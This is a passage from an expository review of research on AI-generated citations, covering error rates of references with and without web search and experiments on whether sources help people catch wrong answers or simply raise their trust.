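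A model may not have written these references from memory. The Decoder suggests careless use of AI search as the likely cause, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. Most of the references were also based on real sources. The case is better evidence that garbled references can get through a large firm's checks than that models invent papers outright.

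### What search changes

Web search should reduce fabricated references, because the model can copy the details of a page it has just retrieved. Fan and colleagues tested this by running the same models with and without web search, requiring them to cite sources both times. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups. The table shows the share of claims that failed, either because the reference was wrong or because the source didn't support the claim.

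| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law. On the research questions, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Sources that didn't back the claim are harder to catch because someone has to read them, and they remained common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus. One example cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

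These figures measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a model without search states a correct fact but attaches a bad reference, the claim still counts as a failure. The programming questions in the same study come closer to measuring correctness, because the judge checked whether the software packages and functions in the answer exist. With search, the share of answers containing an invented package or function fell from 32.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.2 but rose slightly for Opus, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

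How much search can improve accuracy depends on the subject. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models without browsing make errors in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics. That leaves little for search to fix. GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA suggest that search also doesn't improve accuracy when the pages it finds are misleading.

A model may also ignore what it retrieves. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a fact in the retrieved passages to test whether a model's answer would change with it. Sometimes the model answered from memory instead. One small model did this 3.6 times as often when the altered value was far from the original as when it was close, and another did it 2.1 times as often. Retrieving more passages made little difference. Answering from memory can be good judgement if the altered fact is absurd, but if the model still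 cites the passage, it cites a source that contradicts its answer.

### Whether citing makes the answer more accurate

Displaying citations can't by itself make an answer more accurate. Software can remove them without changing the rest of the text, as OpenAI did when it compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's. If answers with citations are more often right, the cause must be how the model wrote them. The retrieved text may have helped, or the need to cite may have limited the model to claims it could support. Having to cite could also make answers worse by steering the model toward claims that are easy to source or away from the question.

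To separate these effects, researchers would have to give a model the same documents twice and ask for citations only one of those times. They would then have to remove the citation marks and have people grade both answers for accuracy without knowing which was which. No published study seems to have done this with a current commercial model.

Adding "cite your sources" to a question doesn't isolate the effect of citations, because it can also make the model search the web. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for 12.1% of plain questions and 88.4% of those that asked for sources. If the answers with sources were better, the search could be the whole reason.

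The closest experiments use small open models, and their results conflict. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on example answers with citations answered correctly less often than one trained on examples without them. They suspect that the citation marks disrupt the writing patterns the model learned earlier. Their own training method, which ties each mark to the content of its source, reduced the loss of accuracy. This is evidence about one way of teaching a small model to cite, and a large model that already cites fluently may not lose as much accuracy.

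In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) report that scores on biomedical yes-or-no questions rose from 38.6 to 81.8 out of 100 when the prompt asked for citations. But the models often ignored that request on yes-or-no questions. When software enforced the citation format, the score was only 63.9, and on a second set of yes-or-no questions it fell below the score without citations (38.5 against 49.0). The citations themselves therefore probably don't explain the gain. It is also unclear whether the models had the same documents to read when they weren't asked to cite. If they didn't, the gain could come from retrieval.

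AI answers with better citations aren't necessarily more accurate. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the evidence supports each statement before writing the final answer. When the researchers removed the check, the citations got much worse, but the answers were about as accurate as before.

Comparisons between products suggest the same thing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the news, with all six instructed to cite sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection between citation and accuracy, and the results by language suggest a possible cause. Answers in Hindi had both fewer citations and lower accuracy, which the researchers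 think is because the search found too little relevant material to cite or answer from.

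## Experiments on whether sources help people catch wrong answers

Citations could help people judge an answer even if they don't improve the answer. Few experiments have tested this by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept, and most of those compare different forms of evidence rather than answers with and without sources.

### Answers with and without sources

The largest direct comparison is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). They recruited 308 adults in the United States and registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, each after reading a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity and made half of them wrong without telling the participants.

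Replies came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three links, both or neither. Each person saw one right and one wrong reply of each kind. They could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Confidence after a wrong answer (out of 7) | Time spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
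| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 63 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, as would be expected if the explanations were merely persuasive. When people saw links without an explanation, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The increase in accepting right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the links' effects on right and wrong answers was.

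Commercial assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the last row is closest to what people see in practice. Adding links to an explanation raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 17.2% to 23.1%, but they still accepted about three-quarters of them.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong and they mostly accepted its answer. People took longer with links, by about 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people slowed down when a page contradicted the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta for that reason.

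Which format is best depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, people judged 52.6% of answers correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If the rates in the table held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 69% correctly with links alone and 74% with both. The two formats would do equally well for a system that was right about 57% of the time. The format that helps people catch the most errors can lead them to misjudge more answers overall, because they also reject more right answers.

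These scores are all low because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. On questions like this, people's intuition often agrees with the wrong answer, so sources may be more helpful or less helpful when people know something about the subject.

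### What happened when people opened the links

The table shows how often participants who opened at least one link gave the correct answer, compared with those who relied on the reply alone.

| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links offered but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link did much better, but they took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08). They chose to open the links, so they may have been more careful or interested to begin with. The comparison therefore can't show how much the pages themselves helped.

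Even so, people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that the links were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Some people may have opened a page without finding the right passage, or found it and misread it.

People also opened links about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong, so they don't seem to have picked out the doubtful answers to check.

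In a smaller study by the same researchers, sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant believed its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and answered correctly. But across the study, people who had checked sources still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in 4 of 30 cases.

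People can also spot an error when a reply contradicts itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people rejected 30.3% of those answers, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Most people still missed these errors, which they could have found without opening a source. With only three such explanations, the difference in rejection rates may partly reflect differences between the questions.

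*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for data analysis. Citations to the steps of an analysis led people to rate correct claims higher and incorrect ones lower.

### Retrieved passages against AI explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing readers the relevant passages, so they don't have to search a page, with having a model read the evidence and explain what it means. The model was an early version of ChatGPT. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

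One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each claim, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and the explanation it based on the same paragraphs.

| Evidence shown | All claims judged correctly | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

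People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. That overall accuracy depends on ChatGPT having judged 78% of the claims correctly. When it was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no evidence. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them hesitate.

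The other two groups tested possible remedies. One group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people did no better than with passages alone. The arguments for the wrong side were sometimes poor. For example, ChatGPT argued against the Neptune claim partly by citing proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already visited.

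The last group saw both the passages and an explanation that cited them, which is the closest of the five setups to a modern cited answer. Si and colleagues reported no benefit from adding the explanation to the passages. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and current models would make fewer mistakes on these claims. But a convincing wrong explanation can still mislead people when mistakes are rare, and people may check less carefully then.

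Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison and included the full document. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One, for example, gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta, Canada.

One group had the whole article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the extracted detail. The third had a model's explanation of why the detail was correct.

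| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the differences in acceptance were. Because about 30% of the details were wrong, these averages suggest that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with passages and 41% with explanations. The same calculation suggests that they rejected about 9% of the correct details with the full article, 16% with passages and 2% with explanations. Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups on wrong details.

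Explanations make checking faster, but not by enough to make up for the errors people miss. At the speeds in the table, an hour of checking would cover about 79 details with the full article, 109 with passages and 142 with explanations. In that hour, a checker would catch about 17 errors and miss 6 with the full article, catch about 26 and miss 6 with passages, and catch about 17 and miss 25 with explanations. These figures are rough because the recorded times exclude incorrect judgements.

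Passages worked less well when the information was spread across an article. For simple details such as a location, the form of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy. For summaries and lists, people were most accurate with the full article and significantly less accurate with explanations. Accuracy with passages was in between, but the difference from the full article could be due to chance. A short extract may leave out what the reader needs, and people shown passages seem to have rejected more details as a result.

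The test put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the detail. Even so, the model sometimes argued that a wrong detail was wrong. A model asked for an honest verdict would probably mislead people less often. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence, so the experiment measures how well each form of evidence works for people who use it.

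### Quotation, paraphrase and shorter citations

The wording of an answer also affects how long it takes to check. For *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 trained annotators on each decision about whether citations fully supported a sentence. The sentences came from answers to 480 questions, including Google searches and requests for medical advice. No annotator checked citations in more than one version of the answer to the same question.

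Worledge and colleagues define the forms by how a sentence relates to the passages it cites. A paraphrase contains the same information as the passages. An "entailed" sentence follows from the passages but may leave out some of their information. An "abstractive" sentence can also add claims that the passages don't support.

| How the sentence was written | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|
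| Quotation | 10% |
| Paraphrase | 11% |
| Entailed | 15% |
| Abstractive | 24% |
| Written by GPT-4 without sources, with citations added later | 57% |
| Google Gemini, August and September 2024 | 83% |

Quotations were the quickest to check. Paraphrasing them increased the time by more than 40%, although the information stayed the same. Sentences with citations added later took about three times as long as quotations, possibly partly because they averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quotations. But Gemini's sentences never had more than one citation and still took longer to check than the entailed sentences.

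These results fit the reason GopherCite's developers gave for quoting sources, but annotators generally found the less literal answers more useful, as in the 2023 audit of AI search products. For example, one question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer joined four sentences about the films and their directors, so the reader had to work out the answer. The entailed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British.

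The times are for single sentences, so they overstate the difference between whole answers. The entailed answers had fewer sentences to check, 776 in total compared with 1,381 for the quoted ones. Worledge and colleagues measured how quickly annotators judged whether a source supported a sentence, but had no separate set of correct judgments to compare theirs with. The experiment can't show whether the faster judgments were as accurate, or whether annotators would have noticed a false claim that its source supported.

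Citing a smaller part of the source also saves time. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects specific passages before writing each sentence and then cites only those. Its much shorter citations cut fact-checking time by almost half.

### Links to individual numbers

A citation can be even narrower, pointing to a single entry in a table. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a system in which the model writes the name of a table entry wherever it needs a number, and software fills in the value. When a reader hovers over the number, the system shows a label for what it measures and highlights the matching table entry.

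In one experiment, 60 people checked summaries of basketball games against the official statistics. Each person read four summaries, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing one error, which the researchers planted by replacing a number with a different statistic whose value differed by at most two. They paid participants extra for correct verdicts.

People took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 minutes without, a saving of about 20%. They were equally likely to find the errors either way. They rated their confidence slightly higher with links (4.63 out of 5) than without (4.44).

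The links didn't help people find more errors, which is a little surprising because they could expose the planted ones directly. In a practice example, the text said Stephen Curry had scored 38 points when he had scored 37, and the label on the number showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. People without links could find the same error by looking up Curry's score in the table, so the links may have made that search shorter but no more likely to succeed.

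This is also an unusually favourable case for citations, because the table was known to be right, every number had one correct source, and the references were more than 99% accurate in a separate test. Most claims in an AI answer are harder to match to evidence. Even with a correct table, a summary can describe a number wrongly, for example by giving the correct score but calling a close game a rout.

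*HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts in a question that a model uses in its reasoning. In 240 cases, people took nearly 25% less time to judge the final answer when they saw the highlights, but the highlights also tended to make them believe the answer was right.

### Evidence from AI agents and research papers

Checking answers from AI agents that operate websites is a different problem, because the answers may depend on searches and filters as well as on text. *HANSEL* (2026) describes an interface that opens the pages an agent used, restores the searches and filters it applied, and highlights the evidence. If the agent looked for student apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the mistake and change the location on the page.

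Fourteen people did four tasks with this interface and four with an ordinary interface that had links. Both interfaces also showed a log of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and people had up to five minutes to accept or correct each answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying an annual museum membership instead of day tickets.

When people gave the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with links. With links, they often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. With HANSEL, they finished half of these tasks without leaving the interface.

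Participants were right in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with links. When the agent was wrong, they were right in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with links. The experiment was too small to show whether either interface was better. If the true rates were 82% and 75%, researchers would need roughly 500 cases per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 16% of the highlighted extracts were irrelevant or not visible on the page.

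None of these formats shows readers which relevant information in its sources an answer has left out. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to show this for research papers. Their system splits both the answer and the papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims match claims in the papers and which relevant claims in the papers are missing from the answer. This could help readers notice cherry-picking within a source, but it can't reveal a contrary study that nobody has loaded into the system.

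Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary citations, which showed the quoted source text, for another. In both tasks, they edited a draft that an AI had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not score the edited drafts for accuracy. They measured reliance by how little of the draft each person changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

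A score of 1 means that the person left the draft alone. The formula ignores common words such as "the".

Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. Reliance hardly changed, at 0.73 and 0.75, and the researchers edited the AI's text no more than they had with ordinary citations.

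Time pressure may explain this. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and people found PaperTrail harder to use than ordinary citations. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The measure is also weak, because correcting one false number barely changes the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style changes it a lot. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors.

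### Which forms saved time and which caught errors

| Comparison | Effect on checking time | Effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Links instead of no sources (Kim and colleagues) | Longer | More |
| Passages instead of a full article (Irons and colleagues) | 28% shorter | No clear loss |
| AI explanation instead of a full article (Irons and colleagues) | 45% shorter | Far fewer |
| AI explanation instead of passages (Si and colleagues) | 60% shorter | Fewer |
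| Quotation instead of paraphrase (Worledge and colleagues) | Shorter | Not measured |
| Linked numbers instead of plain text (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | About 20% shorter | No difference |
| Highlighted live pages instead of links (*HANSEL*) | 22% shorter | No clear difference |

No form of evidence has clearly made checking faster and also helped people catch more errors. Retrieved passages have worked best. People checked claims faster with them than with a full article, without a clear loss of accuracy, and judged far more claims correctly with them than with no evidence. AI explanations saved the most time, but largely because they persuaded people to accept the answer.

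The time savings also depend on what the reader would have done without the sources. Passages and highlights save time for someone who would have checked the source anyway. For someone who would have accepted or rejected the answer on instinct, any source adds time, as the links did for Theta's readers.

Most of these experiments also gave people better evidence than a typical AI product would. Theta's links were usually accurate, the conservation passages came from the right article, and the basketball statistics were correct. In the 2026 audits, by contrast, a large share of citations did not support the text. The benefit of sources in everyday use is therefore probably smaller than in these experiments.

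None of these experiments directly tested how much work citations save. That would require giving some people a cited answer and others the same answer without citations, letting both groups search the web freely, and comparing their speed and accuracy. Kim and colleagues came closest, but they asked people not to search, so their results show only that links are better than having nothing to check.

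## Experiments on how citations change trust

In other experiments, researchers ask participants to rate how much they trust an answer, how accurate it seems, or how willing they would be to share it, instead of counting the errors they catch. Researchers can collect these ratings on any question, even one with no agreed answer, but a rise in trust can be good or bad.

### When higher trust is a mistake

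A person's trust in an AI system is calibrated when their confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a reader thinks the answers have a 70% chance of being right, and seeing citations raises this to 80%. This improves the reader's calibration if the system is right 85% of the time, but worsens it if the system is right 60% of the time. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't tell from trust ratings whether citations improved calibration unless they also know how accurate the answers are.

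A reader can also have the right level of trust on average and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. This would be true, for example, of someone who is 85% confident in every answer from the more accurate system. Citations help with checking only if they widen the gap between how much people trust right answers and how much they trust wrong ones.

### Real, random and missing citations

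*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer.

Some participants got citations that were the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer, while others got random web addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. All the citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and participants had to hover over a number to see the address.

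Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation made a significant difference, but having five instead of one did not. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that real citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with real ones.

Those two figures imply that random citations added only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. With groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the regression doesn't compare random citations with no citations.

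The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. People could tell a citation was random only by hovering over it, which they did for about a tenth of cited answers. If only those answers lost trust, their ratings would have to fall about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But answers whose random citations people inspected still had an average rating of 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers.

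Chance differences between the groups are a plausible explanation. The analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and some people are more trusting than others. If two ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the margins of error should be √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times as wide. The benefit of real citations over none would still be statistically significant, but the difference between real and random ones would not.

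### Why people who checked gave lower ratings

Participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did so at least once. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the answers they checked. They decided for themselves when to check and probably checked answers they already doubted, so checking may not have lowered their trust, even though the abstract describes a decrease in trust when participants checked.

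An invented example shows how doubt alone could produce the pattern. A reader sees 100 cited answers and doubts 20 of them. The reader would give the doubtful answers a rating of 6 out of 10 and the other 80 a rating of 8.5. The reader checks 10 of the doubtful answers and 4 of the others, and checking doesn't change any ratings. The checked answers average 6.7 and the unchecked ones 8.2. Even if every check reassured the reader and added half a point, the checked answers would still average lower.

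Ding and colleagues' own theory also implies that distrust makes people more likely to check an answer's sources, because they treat trust as a willingness to leave someone unmonitored. General scepticism could add to the correlation, because sceptical people may check more often and give lower ratings throughout.

Two other results from the experiment count against the idea that checking lowered trust. The researchers randomly assigned how many citations each person saw. Of the people who saw five, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. If checking did much damage to trust, the group with five citations should have given lower trust ratings, but its ratings were slightly higher. The extra citations could have raised trust in some other way and hidden a loss. Ding and colleagues also expected people who found a random citation when checking to trust the next few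 answers less, but they saw no significant change in the ratings.

A direct test would ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to read the cited page before rating the answer. In this experiment, "checking" a citation meant only looking at a web address.

### The same text with and without links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults, run in March and April 2024. The experiment used nine answers from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral kept the text of the answers the same, whereas everyone in Ding and colleagues' experiment read different answers.

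One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another group of 785 saw the same answers with clickable links. Other groups saw the answers presented in other ways. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

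| Change to the presentation | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Presenting the text as an ordinary search result, not AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Adding an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Highlighting how certain each statement is | −0.157 | −0.179 |

The effects of links are small. An increase of 0.091 is equivalent to one person in eleven raising their score by one point while everyone else's stays the same. It is roughly 0.07 standard deviations, compared with about 0.17 for real citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Highlighting some statements as uncertain lowered trust by more than links raised it.

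To check whether the effects could be due to chance, Li and Aral shuffled the participants among the groups 500 times and recalculated the differences each time. The shuffled groups showed an effect at least as large as the real one 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% of the time for sharing. This is reasonable evidence that links have some effect, though it is weaker evidence than the main regression suggests.

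Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. They also had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. How often people used AI didn't significantly change the effect, although Li and Aral list people with less AI experience among the most vulnerable in their conclusion.

Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the links mattered by creating a version of seven answers with one faulty link in each. The faulty link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers with a faulty link and four with the original links. A faulty link lowered trust by only 0.021 points and willingness to share by 0.008, and both differences could be due to chance.

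Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. But the other links in each answer they tested were valid, so their test shows only that one bad link among good ones reduces trust little. An answer in which every link is fake might lose more trust, at least among people who click.

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more, mostly on the first few answers. But people whose first answer contained a faulty link didn't trust that answer significantly less. The click counts include every click on the page, so they don't show how many people opened a link.

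Two of the nine answers were already faulty when Li and Aral collected them. One, about government policies to fight inflation, listed higher spending and tax cuts, which are ways to fight deflation. It cited an article whose title was about deflation, so anyone who opened the link could have seen the mistake. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust and willingness to share, along with civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. This is the study's clearest sign that links raised trust in a faulty answer, but it is only one answer, and Li and Aral had not set out to test this.

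### Source labels on a screenshot

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found less effect. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly each saw a screenshot of one short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's answer was about caring for a snake plant, solving a simple physics problem or taking labetalol, a blood pressure drug.

Half of the answers in the screenshots were wrong. One wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. Each screenshot had source icons, one of several messages about the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither.

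Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The type of indicator explained only 0.2% of the variation in these ratings, after setting aside variation due to other factors (partial eta squared = 0.002). The highest average rating that Warren and colleagues report was 3.79, for answers with source icons, compared with 3.66 for answers with a confidence percentage. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two indicators, or between any indicator and none.

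Trust varied slightly more. Source icons and simple labels of high or low confidence both produced more trust than percentages did, but neither differed significantly from having no indicator.

The confidence messages show miscalibration more clearly. Warren and colleagues paired both high- and low-confidence messages with right and wrong answers, so the messages didn't indicate accuracy. People still rated answers with high-confidence messages as more accurate than those with low-confidence messages (3.77 against 3.62). Whether the answer was right made about the same difference (3.77 against 3.62), and the effect of the message didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was right. The main comparison of source icons combines right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the icons helped people tell them apart.

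Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence message, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The indicators no longer made a significant difference to trust, but their effects could still be harmful outside the experiment. People who have just learned that an answer is wrong don't need a source icon or a confidence label to judge it, while ordinary readers usually have to decide what to believe without being told.

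### Citations in a live conversation

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), He and Liu tested citations during longer conversations. They had 394 people research a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay about it. The participants asked a model from Perplexity at least four questions of their own. One group saw no sources, and everyone else saw them in one of four layouts, including a sidebar that lined up each source with the text that cited it.

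Citations did not generally make the chatbot seem more credible, but for people who used the sidebar, credibility increased with the number of citations. The sidebar also seemed to change people's opinions about the question more than having no sources did.

That last result is less certain than it sounds. The main estimate, 1.89 in the units of the statistical model, is for a conversation with no citations. The estimated effect shrinks by 0.06 with each citation, although that decline was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with a similar task and the same Perplexity model, people saw about 26 citations each. At that number, the estimated effect would be about 0.33.

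The later experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), compared the same four layouts with 372 people. The layout made no significant difference to trust, confidence or how transparent the system seemed. Everyone saw sources, so the experiment didn't retest the earlier findings on citations, but it suggests that trust doesn't depend much on where the sources appear.

### Why the results differ

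The experiments differ in several ways that could affect trust:

| Experiment | Could people inspect the sources? | Who chose the questions? | What the citations were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Web addresses only | Participants | No citations, and random ones |
| Li and Aral | Yes, by clicking | Researchers | No links, and one faulty link |
| Warren and colleagues | No | Researchers | No indicator, and confidence messages |
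| He and Liu, 2025 | Yes, by clicking | Participants, on a set topic | No sources |

The experiments may disagree partly because some were too small to detect a small effect. Warren and colleagues showed source icons alone to roughly 515 people and no indicator to about as many. With one rating per person, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, before correcting for multiple comparisons. They would usually miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. He and Liu's 2025 experiment, with about 79 people per group, would usually miss anything below about 0.45 standard deviations. A small increase in trust is therefore consistent with all four experiments.

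Opening a cited source could raise a reader's trust if the page supports the answer, or lower it if the page reveals a mistake. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a static image and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only whether source icons look reassuring. Warren and colleagues note that the image also removed the effort of clicking, and that participants had little reason to study the icons because they didn't have to act on the answer.

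People who ask their own questions may already know something about the subject. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political and factual questions more than other answers, and suggest that people phrase political questions in ways that fit their existing views. Citations may add little when a reader already has a firm opinion. That could explain why links had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control and immigration in Li and Aral's study, but Li and Aral didn't test this explanation.

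The stakes were low in every experiment, since nobody had to take a drug or vote based on an answer. Even in an imaginary situation, people trusted the answer about the drug labetalol less than the ones about plants or physics. A patient deciding what dose to take might pay far more attention to the sources or ignore the chatbot.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested whether people prefer a well-sourced answer to a badly sourced one, which is a different question from whether real citations produce more trust than none. Participants saw pairs of answers, one based on relevant passages and the other either incomplete or written without sources. They first said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with accurate information about the quality of each answer.

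Before seeing this information, people trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 judgements, and afterwards in 165. This is a much larger change than in the other experiments, but the information made the choice easier. Some of the worse answers were labelled as having "no traceable origin", a warning that ordinary citations don't include. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgements.

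Participants' comments also suggest that the effect depends on the question. Some people relied on sources when an answer contained figures they couldn't otherwise verify, but dismissed sources for questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### How to measure miscalibrated trust

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes an experiment in which 405 people rated the credibility of true and false health information from 1 to 5. The information appeared as an online article, a conversation with an AI system or a forum discussion. The experiment could reveal miscalibrated trust because it included both true and false information, but it did not test citations.

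| Format | True information | False information | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| AI conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 | 3.02 |

People gave the forum the highest average credibility rating, but they were worst at telling true from false information there. They rated true information about equally credible in all three formats, so the forum's higher average came almost entirely from higher ratings for false information.

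The same comparison would work for citations:

change in discrimination = (rise in trust in right answers) − (rise in trust in wrong answers)

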